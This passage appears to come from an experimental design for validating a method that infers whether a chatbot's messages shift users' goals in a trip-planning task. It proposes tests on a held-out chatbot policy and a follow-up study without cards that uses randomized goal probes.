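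The hardest part would be predicting what happens with a chatbot the method has never seen. New participants would have the same card rules as the influence group, but their chatbot would always take action 0. After five turns, about 80 percent should have their original goal. A model that had learned only the average switching rate of 0.175 would predict 56 percent. With 100 participants, the difference would be easy to see.

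With the cards, researchers know participants' true goals, but a new card instructs people to change goals, and persuasion may work differently. A follow-up study could remove the cards and let people plan trips they actually want to take. The chatbot would still vary its messages at random, and the researchers would ask a random half of the participants about their goals at unpredictable moments, without giving the method their answers. Comparing the two halves would show whether being asked changes how people choose. If a method succeeds with cards but its inferred switches don't match these answers, either its model of how people's own goals change is wrong or the answers are unreliable. Testing whether the method can predict the choices of another group, which uses a chatbot with a different policy, would help distinguish these explanations because the test doesn't rely on people's reports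 of their goals.
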